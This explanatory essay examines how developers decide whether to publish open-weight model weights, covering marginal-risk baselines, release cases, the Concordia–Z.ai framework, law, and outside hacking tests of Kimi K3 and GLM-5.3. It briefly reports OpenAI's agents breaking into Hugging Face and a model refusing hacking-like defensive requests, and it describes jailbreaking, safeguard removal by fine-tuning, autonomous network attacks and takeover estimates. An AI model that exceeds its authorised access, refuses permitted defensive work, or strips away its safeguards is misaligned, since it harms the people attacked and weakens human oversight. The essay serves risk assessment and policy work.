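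Leaving the safeguards on has the opposite bias, because they sometimes fail. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI reported finding weaknesses in every system it tested. But it also found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. What an attacker can get from a closed model therefore lies somewhere between the second and last rows. The operator can reduce it by improving the safeguards, but can no longer do so once the weights are released.

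Comparing the new model with a search engine attributes to it all the help that AI already provides, so the comparison overstates what one more release adds. The advantage is that this baseline doesn't rise every time somebody publishes a model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines that exclude modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from those that include the most dangerous models already available. Its review of company policies found that developers didn't consistently specify which kind they used. Without that information, a statement that a model provides "no significant uplift" could mean that it is harmless, or only that it is no worse than a dangerous rival.

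The tuned open model is the best comparison for estimating marginal risk, but equal scores don't make two models interchangeable. According to Williams and colleagues, a company can weaken its safeguards to match a rival's without increasing the risk of misuse only if attackers know about the rival model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both models together. The same conditions apply to publishing weights. A release by a famous company may attract people who had never heard of the existing model, and a model that runs on a laptop is easier to use in private than one that needs a data centre.

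The condition about using both models is the easiest to miss. Suppose that the existing model and the new one each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, with only 25 in common. Together they answer 55, a gain that comparing their average scores would not show. The practical gain would be smaller, because a novice often couldn't tell which model was right. Testers can check for a gain by reporting how many questions the new model answers correctly that the available ones don't.

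### When small increases add up

Even an accurate comparison can lead to a bad result if developers repeat it, as Wallace and colleagues themselves warned in the gpt-oss study.

Suppose the best available open model scores 40% and the threshold is 54%. Five developers then release models in turn, each scoring 3 points more than the one before, so the scores are 43%, 46%, 49%, 52% and 55%. If the rule allows any release that adds no more than 5 points, all five pass, including the last, which crosses the threshold even though it adds no more than each of the others did.

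The individual steps may be too small to detect. On a test of 250 questions, a difference of 3 points between two models is well within chance error, so each developer could report that its model was not significantly better than what was already available. The total rise of 15 points is far too large to be chance, but nobody would see it without comparing the fifth model with the original.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this pattern "risk creep". Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating up. They also warn that companies could be legally liable when several models contribute to the same harm. They compare this to a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough. Each company can say that the worker would have become ill without exposure at its mine, but courts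 in some countries would still hold all of them liable.

A fixed baseline would prevent this. If every developer had to compare its model with the original score of 40, the second release would add 6 points and fail. The 2025 paper *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* rejects moving baselines for open weights altogether, describing judging each open release against the previous one as "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

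The main objection to a fixed limit is that it may outlast its usefulness. If a careless developer publishes a model that scores 60%, the limit still forbids everyone else from releasing one that scores 56%, even though attackers already have a better one. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could handicap careful developers while others proceed.

These objections justify an exception, but not a general rule that small increases are acceptable. Below the threshold, a developer doesn't need the marginal argument, because the model passes on its own. Above it, the argument is reasonable only if the model adds nothing to the weights already in circulation, even when it is tuned and combined with other models. A model that scores 55% when the best available model scores 52% doesn't meet that condition.

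### How far open models trail closed ones

Several organisations have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. They usually find the most recent closed model that an open one matches, then count the months between the two releases.

| Measured by | Test | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks it chose itself | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
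| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| UK AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI | Internal hacking evaluations | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |

CAISI's figure, from May 2026, combines results from very different tests. CAISI used a statistical method developed for school and psychological testing, which gives each model an ability, *θ*, and each question a difficulty, *δ*. The model's chance of answering correctly is then

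*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance. This puts all the models on one scale, even though some of the tests are much harder than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out close to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as good as closed models released two months earlier.

The difference between two months and eight comes largely from the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that were not public, which are harder for a developer to train for. A developer that used DeepSeek's figures to claim that an equally capable model was already available would have exaggerated what people could download.

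UK AISI found that the gap between open and closed models in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. It warns that this doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A gap in months also doesn't measure how much the models differ in ability. If closed models improve quickly, a four-month gap can mean a larger difference in ability than an eight-month gap did a year earlier.

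### Whether these gaps apply to biology

UK AISI's figures cover only hacking, and CAISI's evaluation covered natural sciences but listed no test of dangerous biology. CAISI's overall figure would be a poor guide to biology, because the gap varied widely by subject. On CAISI's hacking benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. On FrontierScience, a set of difficult physics, chemistry and biology problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74%, GPT-5.5 scored 79%, and Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older than DeepSeek's model, scored 72%.

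This suggests that open models may be closer to the frontier in scientific knowledge than in hacking. But GPT-5.4 mini, a much weaker model overall, also scored 74% on FrontierScience, so the test may be poor at separating models. The gap may also be larger in biology, because a developer may filter biology out of its training data and open models may struggle more with long projects than with single questions. UK AISI suggests this difficulty with long projects as one explanation for its finding that open models were four months behind on a general index in 2025 but up to eight months behind on long software tasks.

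The gpt-oss study directly compared its tuned model with o3 in biology, and the two performed roughly the same. OpenAI had released o3 about four months earlier, but ChatGPT agent, which it rated as more dangerous, was also already available. The result covers only one model and is more than a year old.

Evaluators could use the Virology Capabilities Test to get a more current estimate of how far open-weight models lag. GPT-5.5 scored 52% on it in April. If an open-weight model with its refusals removed matched that score in December, it would be about eight months behind on that test. A developer would need several such comparisons, including some with novices, before saying that an equally helpful model was available.

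### "Available soon anyway"

Some developers may want the comparison to include models that nobody has released yet. If open models trail closed ones by only a few months, withholding a model seems merely to delay public access to similar capabilities.

A delay can still be valuable. UK AISI treats the gap between open and closed models in hacking as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similarly capable models without safeguards. In biology, a few months may be too short to develop a vaccine or expand disease surveillance, but the delay reduces the time an attacker has to use the model.

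Suppose a developer assesses the risk over two years and expects a rival to release an equally capable model four months after its own. If the danger is the same every month, the developer's release adds 4 months of exposure to the 20 that would have happened anyway. If there is a 30% chance that the rival releases nothing in those two years, the expected addition becomes 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 24 = 10 months, so a moderate doubt about the forecast more than doubles the added exposure.

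The forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count their competitors' expected models, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Two developers could each publish a dangerous model because they expected the other to, even though neither would have gone first. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* calls this reasoning anti-cooperative because it makes an agreement to hold back less likely. The objection is stronger against counting future models than existing ones, since developers can still influence whether a rival publishes but can't withdraw weights that are already public.

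A short gap is also a reason to wait. If a rival's weights really are four months away, the developer loses only four months by holding back, and it can then test the rival's model instead of guessing how good it will be. If the models are as similar as the developer believes, users will also get much of the benefit soon anyway. If every developer waited for another to go first, nobody would release a model above the threshold, which is what the threshold is for. Developers could still release models below it.

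## Making the release decision and defending it

At the end of testing, a developer may have a tuned model that scores one point below the threshold, a rival model that scores nearly as well, and a reviewer who thinks the testers could have tried harder. Someone still has to turn these findings into an argument for or against publishing the weights, and outsiders can check that argument only if the developer writes it down.

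### The parts of a release case

A release case is a written argument that the evidence justifies publishing a particular set of weights. The table shows what one might contain for the invented developer whose model scored 44% after extra training, against a threshold of 54%.

| Part | What the developer writes down | What would stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The ability, actor, budget, time span and permitted modifications | Any of these still undecided when testing starts |
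| Worst-case result | 44% with refusals removed, biology training and search tools | A score still rising when the testing budget runs out |
| Margin | 5 points for test error and 4 for later gains, making 53% | A total of 54% or more |
| Comparison | The best available open model, tuned equally hard, scores 41% | If the margin fails, any dangerous ability that the available weights lack |
| Outside review | Reviewers' comments on the threshold, the results and the argument | An unresolved objection that could add a point to the total |
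| Final check | Confirmation that the weights to be published are the ones tested | Any later change to the model that nobody has retested |

The developer should fill in the last column before seeing any results, and should show it to the reviewers. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for gpt-oss in advance but never let METR see them.

Someone also needs the authority to stop the release. Under Amazon's safety framework, published for the Paris AI summit in 2025, the testing team reports any result above a threshold to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then decide whether to launch. This makes clear who is responsible, but everyone involved works for the company that wants to launch the model.

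A release case can be weaker than any of its parts. If it depends on five independent assumptions and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 59%. If any of them is wrong, the case no longer gives a reason to believe the model is safe, although the model may still be safe.

A second argument helps less if it relies on the same tests as the first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the biology tests miss a dangerous ability, which would undermine both the margin argument and the comparison argument. Suppose each argument also has its own 10% chance of failing for some other reason. Each then fails 19% of the time. Because they share the tests, they fail together about 11% of the time, compared with about 4% if their failures were independent. A developer with money for one more piece of evidence should therefore usually choose a different kind, such as a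 trial with novices, over another set of written questions.

### Options between publishing and withholding

If the case for releasing the weights fails, the developer can still make the model useful to people. Tse and colleagues suggest that the relevant question is often which release channel to use, and they list several between full publication and no release.

The developer can publish the weights of a **weaker model** and keep its best one on its own servers. Meta did this in October 2026. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that the release followed the launch of Muse Wonder, a more advanced system that Meta wants to keep proprietary. Muse Spark Open is weaker than Muse Wonder, but it has 816 billion parameters, and Meta described it as the most capable American open-weight model to date. A release of this kind therefore still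 needs its own worst-case test.

A developer can run a model on its own servers for some months before deciding whether to release the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported in September that Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.3 without deciding whether to publish its weights, but still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Z.ai and Moonshot have also offered hosted access before publishing weights.

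During this period the developer can see what people ask for, which jailbreaks work and how much the model's abilities improve with better software. It learns much less about what people could do by altering the weights, because users don't have them. Evidence of misuse on the servers is a good reason to cancel the release, but a few months without such evidence is only a weak reason to go ahead.

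**Vetted access.** The developer can give approved researchers the weights so they can study the model's internal workings and try removing its safeguards. The risk of a leak grows with the number of copies. If 50 groups each have a 1% chance of losing control of the weights, the chance that at least one does is 39%, and one leak has the same effect as publication. A safer version lets researchers run their experiments, including fine-tuning, on the developer's servers. But they need the developer's permission, which may be awkward for anyone whose results could embarrass the developer.

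The developer can **delay** release to wait for something specific, such as a new defence or the end of a novice trial. Delay does less harm if the model is already available on a hosted service, since most users can keep using it there. It is hardest on people who need to keep data on their own machines or who can't rely on a foreign company's servers.

### What the November 2026 framework asks for

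The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 connects these options to a model's level of risk. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

- **Green.** The risk is broadly acceptable even if people remove the model's refusals or fine-tune it maliciously. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and monitoring.
- **Yellow.** The risk is tolerable only with extra protection. The developer can choose a staged release, access for vetted researchers or a hosted service while it evaluates the weights.
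- **Red.** The model crosses a "red line", such as one for biological threats. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

A developer places a model in a zone by considering where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses a threshold when the first three factors together create more risk than society can absorb. Whether a model is acceptable might therefore change from year to year. For example, a model's advice on making a virus would be less dangerous if every company that sells synthetic DNA had to screen its orders.

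This is sensible, but it is hard to apply to published weights, which reach every country at once. A developer can't count on DNA screening in one country if an attacker can order from another that doesn't require it. A developer whose release case relies on a defence should name that defence and check whether it exists wherever an attacker would look for a way round it.

The framework also asks developers to estimate, before training begins, how much dangerous ability their safeguards will have to hide, since Dombrowski and colleagues found that this amount grows with model size. Before release, auditors should have full access to the weights and the model's internal states. The accompanying documents should disclose whether the model reasons at length before answering and whether anyone monitors that reasoning or only the final answer.

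The yellow zone is the hardest to apply. A staged release usually ends with publication, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that access controls then become obsolete. A developer could still treat the yellow zone as permission to publish slowly. It would be safer to publish a yellow model's weights only if new evidence, or a durable change to the model, moves it into the green zone. If a model turns out to be red after publication, the only responses left in the framework are those by the rest of society, such as stronger defences.

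The framework is voluntary and takes its red lines from a companion document by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its main practical value may be that Z.ai, a leading publisher of open weights, helped write it, so critics can now judge Z.ai's releases against a standard the company has endorsed.

### What the law requires

According to Constantin, the European Union's AI Act exempts genuinely open-source general-purpose models from part of Article 53, which deals mainly with documentation, unless they carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, so the exemption doesn't cover the most capable models. Some open-weight models might not qualify anyway, because their licences restrict commercial use. Muse Spark Open's licence, for example, has what Meta calls "limited commercial terms".

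A developer of a systemic-risk model has to evaluate it, test it adversarially, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks, whether or not it publishes the weights. Reporting incidents is harder with open weights because the developer may never learn of them. Tse and colleagues write that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if it significantly changes the model's abilities or risk. This rule could apply to METR's hypothetical biology start-up.

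In the United States, the main rule is California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to disclose how they govern and reduce risk. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its most demanding duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. The law doesn't set a level of biological ability above which a company must withhold the weights.

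By August 2026, the federal government had a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk. The Next Web reported at the time that the scheme covered certain closed models and apparently no open ones, whose release cannot be reversed.

Zhang concludes that, for biological weapons and hacking, governments have mostly required transparency and left the technical measures to companies. Official bodies recognise restrictions on publishing weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but they have no clear procedure for deciding when to impose them. A developer can therefore comply with the disclosure rules and still publish a model on weak evidence. The rules are most useful if they require developers to disclose enough detail for outsiders to see that the evidence is weak.

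### How other developers have argued

When Meta published Llama 3 in 2024, its technical report described a study of whether the model helped people plan a biological or chemical attack. Teams of two had six hours to write a fictional plan. Some had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of scientific papers and software for running code. Experts scored the plans and found no significant difference between the two groups. Meta inferred that publishing the weights was unlikely to increase the risk of such attacks.

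This was better evidence than a refusal rate because Meta compared people with and without the model and gave the model tools that a downloader might add. But the participants only wrote plans, and Meta didn't report how many took part, so readers can't tell how large an effect the study could have missed. Meta also didn't report training the model to be more dangerous. The result therefore supports a claim about Llama 3 with good tools in 2024, but not about the most dangerous version an attacker could make.

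Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) instead defends the release by stating that the model met the release thresholds in the company's Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, and reports that the results "demonstrate strong safeguards". It published detailed results in a model card and promised to publish a full evaluation report later.

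Extra safety training helps only while the model keeps its refusals. Meta's announcement recommends software for training the model further, so Meta expects users to modify it. It therefore matters whether the model met the thresholds because it lacked dangerous abilities or because it refused to use them, and the announcement doesn't show which. Meta also published the weights before the full report, so outside experts could not use the report to object before the release.

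The announcement also weakens a common argument for releasing very large models. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power. But Meta worked with the model on two Apple desktop computers, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. Fine-tuning the model is still much harder than running it, but an attacker could download a version someone else has already altered.

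In its 2024 technical report on the first Gemma models, Google acknowledged that the release was irreversible. It defended the release partly by arguing that Gemma would have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger systems were already available. For Gemma 3, in 2025, Google also tested the models' knowledge directly with multiple-choice questions about biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and concluded that their knowledge of these subjects was limited.

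A low knowledge score is the right kind of evidence for a rule-out claim, and it was fairly persuasive for Gemma 3, whose largest model had 27 billion parameters. But the test measured the knowledge Gemma 3 already had, and Google's report did not include an attempt to train it further on biology. The argument from larger systems also weakens each time Google releases a stronger Gemma model, because fewer available models are clearly ahead of it.

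**Mistral.** Ho and Berg's mid-2025 review found no published biological risk evaluations from the French company Mistral. The review came before Mistral Large 4, so it can't show what the company tested before publishing that model. Mistral has since released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A business that runs Large 4 could use Shieldstral to block dangerous requests, but the classifier is no evidence about Large 4's own abilities, because an attacker would not install it.

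In Amazon's tests, Large 4 scored 3.1% on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 35.7%. This gives some support to the argument that Large 4 adds little to what is already available. But it cannot replace a biology test of the model with its refusals removed, because a model that does poorly on long computing tasks might still answer a novice's questions well.

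Amazon's evaluation of a different model, Nova 2.0 Lite, shows why a developer can't reuse a hosted model's safety case for open weights. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* that it scored 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the experts' average. An outside company, Nemesys Insights, then ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants and concluded that the model was below Amazon's threshold for enabling a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon.

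The study found a meaningful improvement in planning radiological attacks. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring, which it could do because it controlled the servers. The outside reviewers agreed that the model was safe to release with its existing trained refusals, content filters and continuous monitoring. That conclusion would not have applied if Amazon had published the model's weights.

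Amazon's announcement of Ergo reports results on coding, science and office work. On Terminal-Bench Science, Ergo scored 21.3%, well below Kimi K3.1 Pro. That would help Amazon argue that Ergo adds little, but only if Ergo is also well below Kimi K3.1 Pro in biology after equal fine-tuning.

Amazon's framework commits the company to publishing information about safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model. If a model crosses a threshold, the framework also requires Amazon to add safeguards and to protect the weights from theft, because a thief could remove those safeguards. Publishing the weights would let anyone remove the safeguards. The framework therefore seems to allow Amazon to publish a model's weights only if the model is below the threshold without relying on any removable safeguard.

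### The argument over openness

The defenders of open weights claim more than that particular models have passed their tests. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg calls for "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He calls it "inherently problematic" to believe that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. He argues that hoping an absolute power will be benevolent has not historically led to safe outcomes.

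Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, makes a more practical case. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's model broke in during the summer of 2026. According to The Next Web, he thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A hosted model might also have helped, but such models can refuse requests that look like hacking, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in SaferAI's tests.

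SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks Delangue's claim is overstated. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't, and that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Defenders of openness can reply that safeguards on closed models can fail too. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Critics answer that xAI and Google can fix those weaknesses for every user.

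Delangue's argument is much stronger for hacking than for biology. Once someone has written a software fix, millions of computers can install it at almost no cost. A vaccine has to go through trials, manufacturing and distribution. Zuckerberg's argument has a similar limit. Giving many people the same tools can stop any one of them from dominating the others, but it does little to stop someone who wants to start an epidemic and doesn't care whether others could start one too.

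His concern about concentrated power is still a good reason not to withhold models casually. It is a stronger argument against restricting all strong open models than against withholding one that has failed a specific biology test. Papadatos's principle doesn't solve the practical problem, because a developer first has to find out whether the abilities it is about to publish are dangerous.

### Weighing expected deaths against benefits

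Another argument for a release is that it might save more people than it would kill. A 2025 forum analysis estimates that publishing open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-protected closed models had that ability. Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic as severe as COVID-19, which the analysis assumes killed about 30 million people.

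The analysis suggests that these models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would cause 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points or a deadlier pandemic. The probability and death estimates both depend on how many people with at least some competence would try to cause a pandemic, which nobody knows well. One reader compared the estimate of 100,000 deaths with the average toll of epidemics since 1900, which is about 2.4 million deaths a year when adjusted for today's population. The models would raise that toll by roughly 4%.

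The analysis then values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To justify that cost on economic grounds alone, open weights would have to raise world output by about 0.1% to 1% more than hosted versions of the same models would. The analysis argues that this is unlikely. This part of the argument is convincing, because most businesses can get most of a model's value through a hosted service, and only the additional value of having the weights should count.

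The case for release depends instead on safety research. The analysis puts the chance that AI systems escape human control and take over at about 30% and expected deaths from this and other large AI risks at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights let outside researchers study and retrain capable models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. The analysis concludes that these benefits probably outweigh the deaths.

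With a world population of 8 billion, 20% is 1.6 billion people. A release that killed 100,000 people would therefore break even if it reduced the larger risk by only one part in 16,000. But an increase of the same size would double the loss, and according to the analysis, open weights may also help outsiders build more powerful AI. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so the conclusion depends on a judgement about whether openness helps or hurts overall. It also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who expects the larger risk to kill 0.1% of humanity would need the release to reduce it by 1.25% to break even.

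The argument also gets weaker over time. The weights stay available, so the deaths could continue every year until better defences arrive, while a model's research value fades as newer ones replace it. If nothing else changed, the deaths would total 500,000 over five years. If equally dangerous weights were already public, one more release would add fewer deaths, but it would probably add less to research too.

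The assumption most open to challenge is that researchers need a public release. Even according to the analysis, the benefits would be substantially lower if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Vetted access could provide much of the research benefit without giving everyone the weights, so the argument may support vetted access more strongly than publication. The analysis also includes recommended precautions for any developer that does publish. Filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, and better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk from models at this level of ability.

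Its practical conclusions are more cautious than the calculation might suggest. The analysis does not recommend campaigning for such releases, but it also advises people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against them. According to the analysis, open weights will become harmful overall once models can greatly speed up AI research or can copy themselves and survive without human help, so a developer using this argument in late 2026 would have to show that its model could not yet do either. The analysis describes publishing a model with a reasonable chance of being this dangerous as a "unilateral and aggressive" act, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

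## Evaluating Chinese open-weight models from outside

Chinese companies release the most capable open-weight models, but they have published very little about whether those models could help someone make a biological weapon. Everyone else relies mainly on tests by foreign governments, non-profits and rival companies, and most of the results appear after the weights are public.

### Five releases and their tests

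The table covers five leading models released between November 2025 and August 2026. Moonshot makes the Kimi models and Z.ai makes the GLM models.

| Model | Hosted access began | Weights public | Tester and date of publication | Version tested | Dangerous biology measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | No separate date given | 6 November 2025 | CAISI, 12 December 2025 | Not specified | No |
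| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No separate date given | By April 2026 | CAISI, 1 May 2026 | Weights on CAISI's servers | No |
| GLM-5.2 | No separate date given | 16 June 2026 | CAISI, 17 July 2026 (finished 8 July) | Weights on CAISI's servers | Only willingness to answer and detail |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Due by 27 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July 2026 | Hosted model | No |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 25 August 2026 | CAISI, 17 September; Anthropic, 29 September; Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute, late October | Released weights (Irregular); not specified for the others | No |

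CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the weights came out. For GLM-5.2 the gap was 31 days, and CAISI (2026) had finished its assessment nine days before publishing the results.

None of these evaluations measured how much a model could help with dangerous biology. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge, mathematics and political censorship. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro left out censorship and added abstract reasoning. The science questions resembled exam questions. In testing GLM-5.2 on FrontierScience, for example, CAISI used the problems from science olympiads, not the ones based on research. A model could do very well on olympiad problems without being able to work out why a virus culture had died.

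CAISI's sensitive biology questions and SaferAI's dual-use tasks provide slightly more evidence about GLM-5.2, but neither organisation removed the model's refusals or trained it further.

Nobody appears to have published a worst-case biology test of any of the five models. Governments may have run such tests privately, and they have good reasons to keep some details secret. But a company deciding whether to host one of these models can't use results it hasn't seen.

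The published tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are about hacking, but they are still useful for judging biology evaluations because they show how much outside testers can learn about a new model and how quickly.

### Kimi K3: a test before the weights

When Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July, it planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July. Kimi K3 is the only one of the five models for which a government published test results before the weights were due.

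UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, so they had to use a hosted model. They write that they ran only a selective set of cyber evaluations because of the "specifics" of the hosting setup, but they don't explain further. One plausible reason is confidentiality, since whoever runs a server can record the questions that testers send to it. That would be an even greater concern with biology questions, some of which are dangerous to reveal. CAISI avoided the problem with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro by running the weights on its own servers.

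The assessment used two tests:

- **ExploitBench** asks a model to build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, in which an attacker can run any code they like on the target. The best closed models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.
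- **The Last Ones** is a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models managed six and seven out of ten.

The single complete attack is good evidence that Kimi K3 has a capability. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone has given it a way in. They add that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

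The failures on ExploitBench are much weaker evidence for a rule-out claim. Even if the 41 tasks were a random sample of similar flaws, a model with no successes could have a true success rate of up to 7%, at 95% confidence. The testers also used the model as Moonshot served it, without training it further. Later results for Z.ai's models suggest how much further training can matter. In Japanese tests that 日本時事新聞 describes, GLM-5.2 never achieved arbitrary code execution on these 41 tasks, but GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built from the same base model, achieved it on seven. Kimi K3 has a different base model, so it might gain more or less from further training.

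The two institutes compared Kimi K3 with other models but did not name a level of ability at which Moonshot should withhold the weights. Their finding that it performed "significantly below" the best closed models was therefore not enough to justify either releasing or withholding them. No government had published a biology test of the model by the time the weights were due. On 17 August, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) already counted Kimi K3 among China's openly distributed models.

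### GLM-5.3: a delay for safety work

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model on 14 August and said it would publish the weights two weeks later. It said it was waiting because it had found the model unexpectedly good at exploiting security flaws. According to eWeek, the company wanted time to complete safety evaluations and security hardening. Axios reports that it also set up tiered access, under which only selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

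*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying weights on safety grounds. Concordia AI later wrote its risk management framework with Z.ai, so it isn't an independent observer, but the delay does seem to have been new in China.

Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's announcement and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier. The newsletter also suggests that the alarm might be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 had never achieved arbitrary code execution.

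That doubt was reasonable in August, but it relied on results for a different model. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI's assessment of 17 September rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The Japanese result of seven successes also supports that rating, so Brockman was right to take the model's abilities seriously. The tests don't show how many more attacks the model would cause, because that also depends on who uses it and how well they could attack without it.

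#### What the delay tested

According to an article by the Italian technology company noze, also titled *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, three days before its deadline. It included a licence, instructions for running the model and detailed notes on how it had measured its benchmark scores. The article mentions no results from the safety evaluation. As of early December 2026, Z.ai does not appear to have published which safety tests it ran during the delay, their results or the threshold that would have stopped the release. None of its stated reasons for the delay concerned biology.

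By noze's dates, the delay lasted eleven days. Moonshot planned the same interval between hosting Kimi K3 and publishing its weights, without citing a safety review. Z.ai also announced the release date before it had finished the evaluation, which suggests it didn't expect the results to change the decision. It may still have found and fixed problems, but outsiders can't tell.

Z.ai added three protections to GLM-5.3: screening for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training would be part of the published weights. Fasano and colleagues, testing for Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The security company Irregular gave the released weights 13 simulated attacks to carry out, and Pogorelec reports that the model refused none of them. If the protections were meant to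 make the weights refuse such work, they largely failed.

A delay can also give defenders time to repair software before attackers get the model. Z.ai kept a public register of flaws that its models and outside partners had found. On 18 August the register contained 2,436 findings, of which Z.ai had disclosed 53, according to an earlier noze article, *GLM-5.3*. It kept the other 2,383 confidential, which usually means that the software's maintainers are still working on a fix or have only recently received one. The maintainers would have had to work very quickly to repair most of these flaws in the week before the weights came out.

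*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the full model's weights were still delayed. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times. All the outside tests in the table are of the full model. Flash is probably less capable, but many more people seem to be using it, so it also deserves a test.

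Z.ai attached one safety condition to the weights. A company that sells access to the model and has annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review, on terms Z.ai sets. The condition might lead a large cloud provider to add filters, but it won't affect a criminal group.

### How outside testers can get a model wrong

On 2 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that the ability to build advanced attacks had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, but by the time it published the report, GLM-5.3 had been available for anyone to download for more than five weeks.

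The institute then tested the newer model, GLM-5.3, on ExploitBench, where it averaged 0.61 out of a possible 16 points. This was well below the 2.80 that GLM-5.2 had scored, and at first it seemed to confirm the institute's conclusion. The institute's records showed that the score was low because, on 32 of the 41 tasks, the model had never called the tool that runs and scores an attack, so any working attack it had written for those tasks earned nothing.

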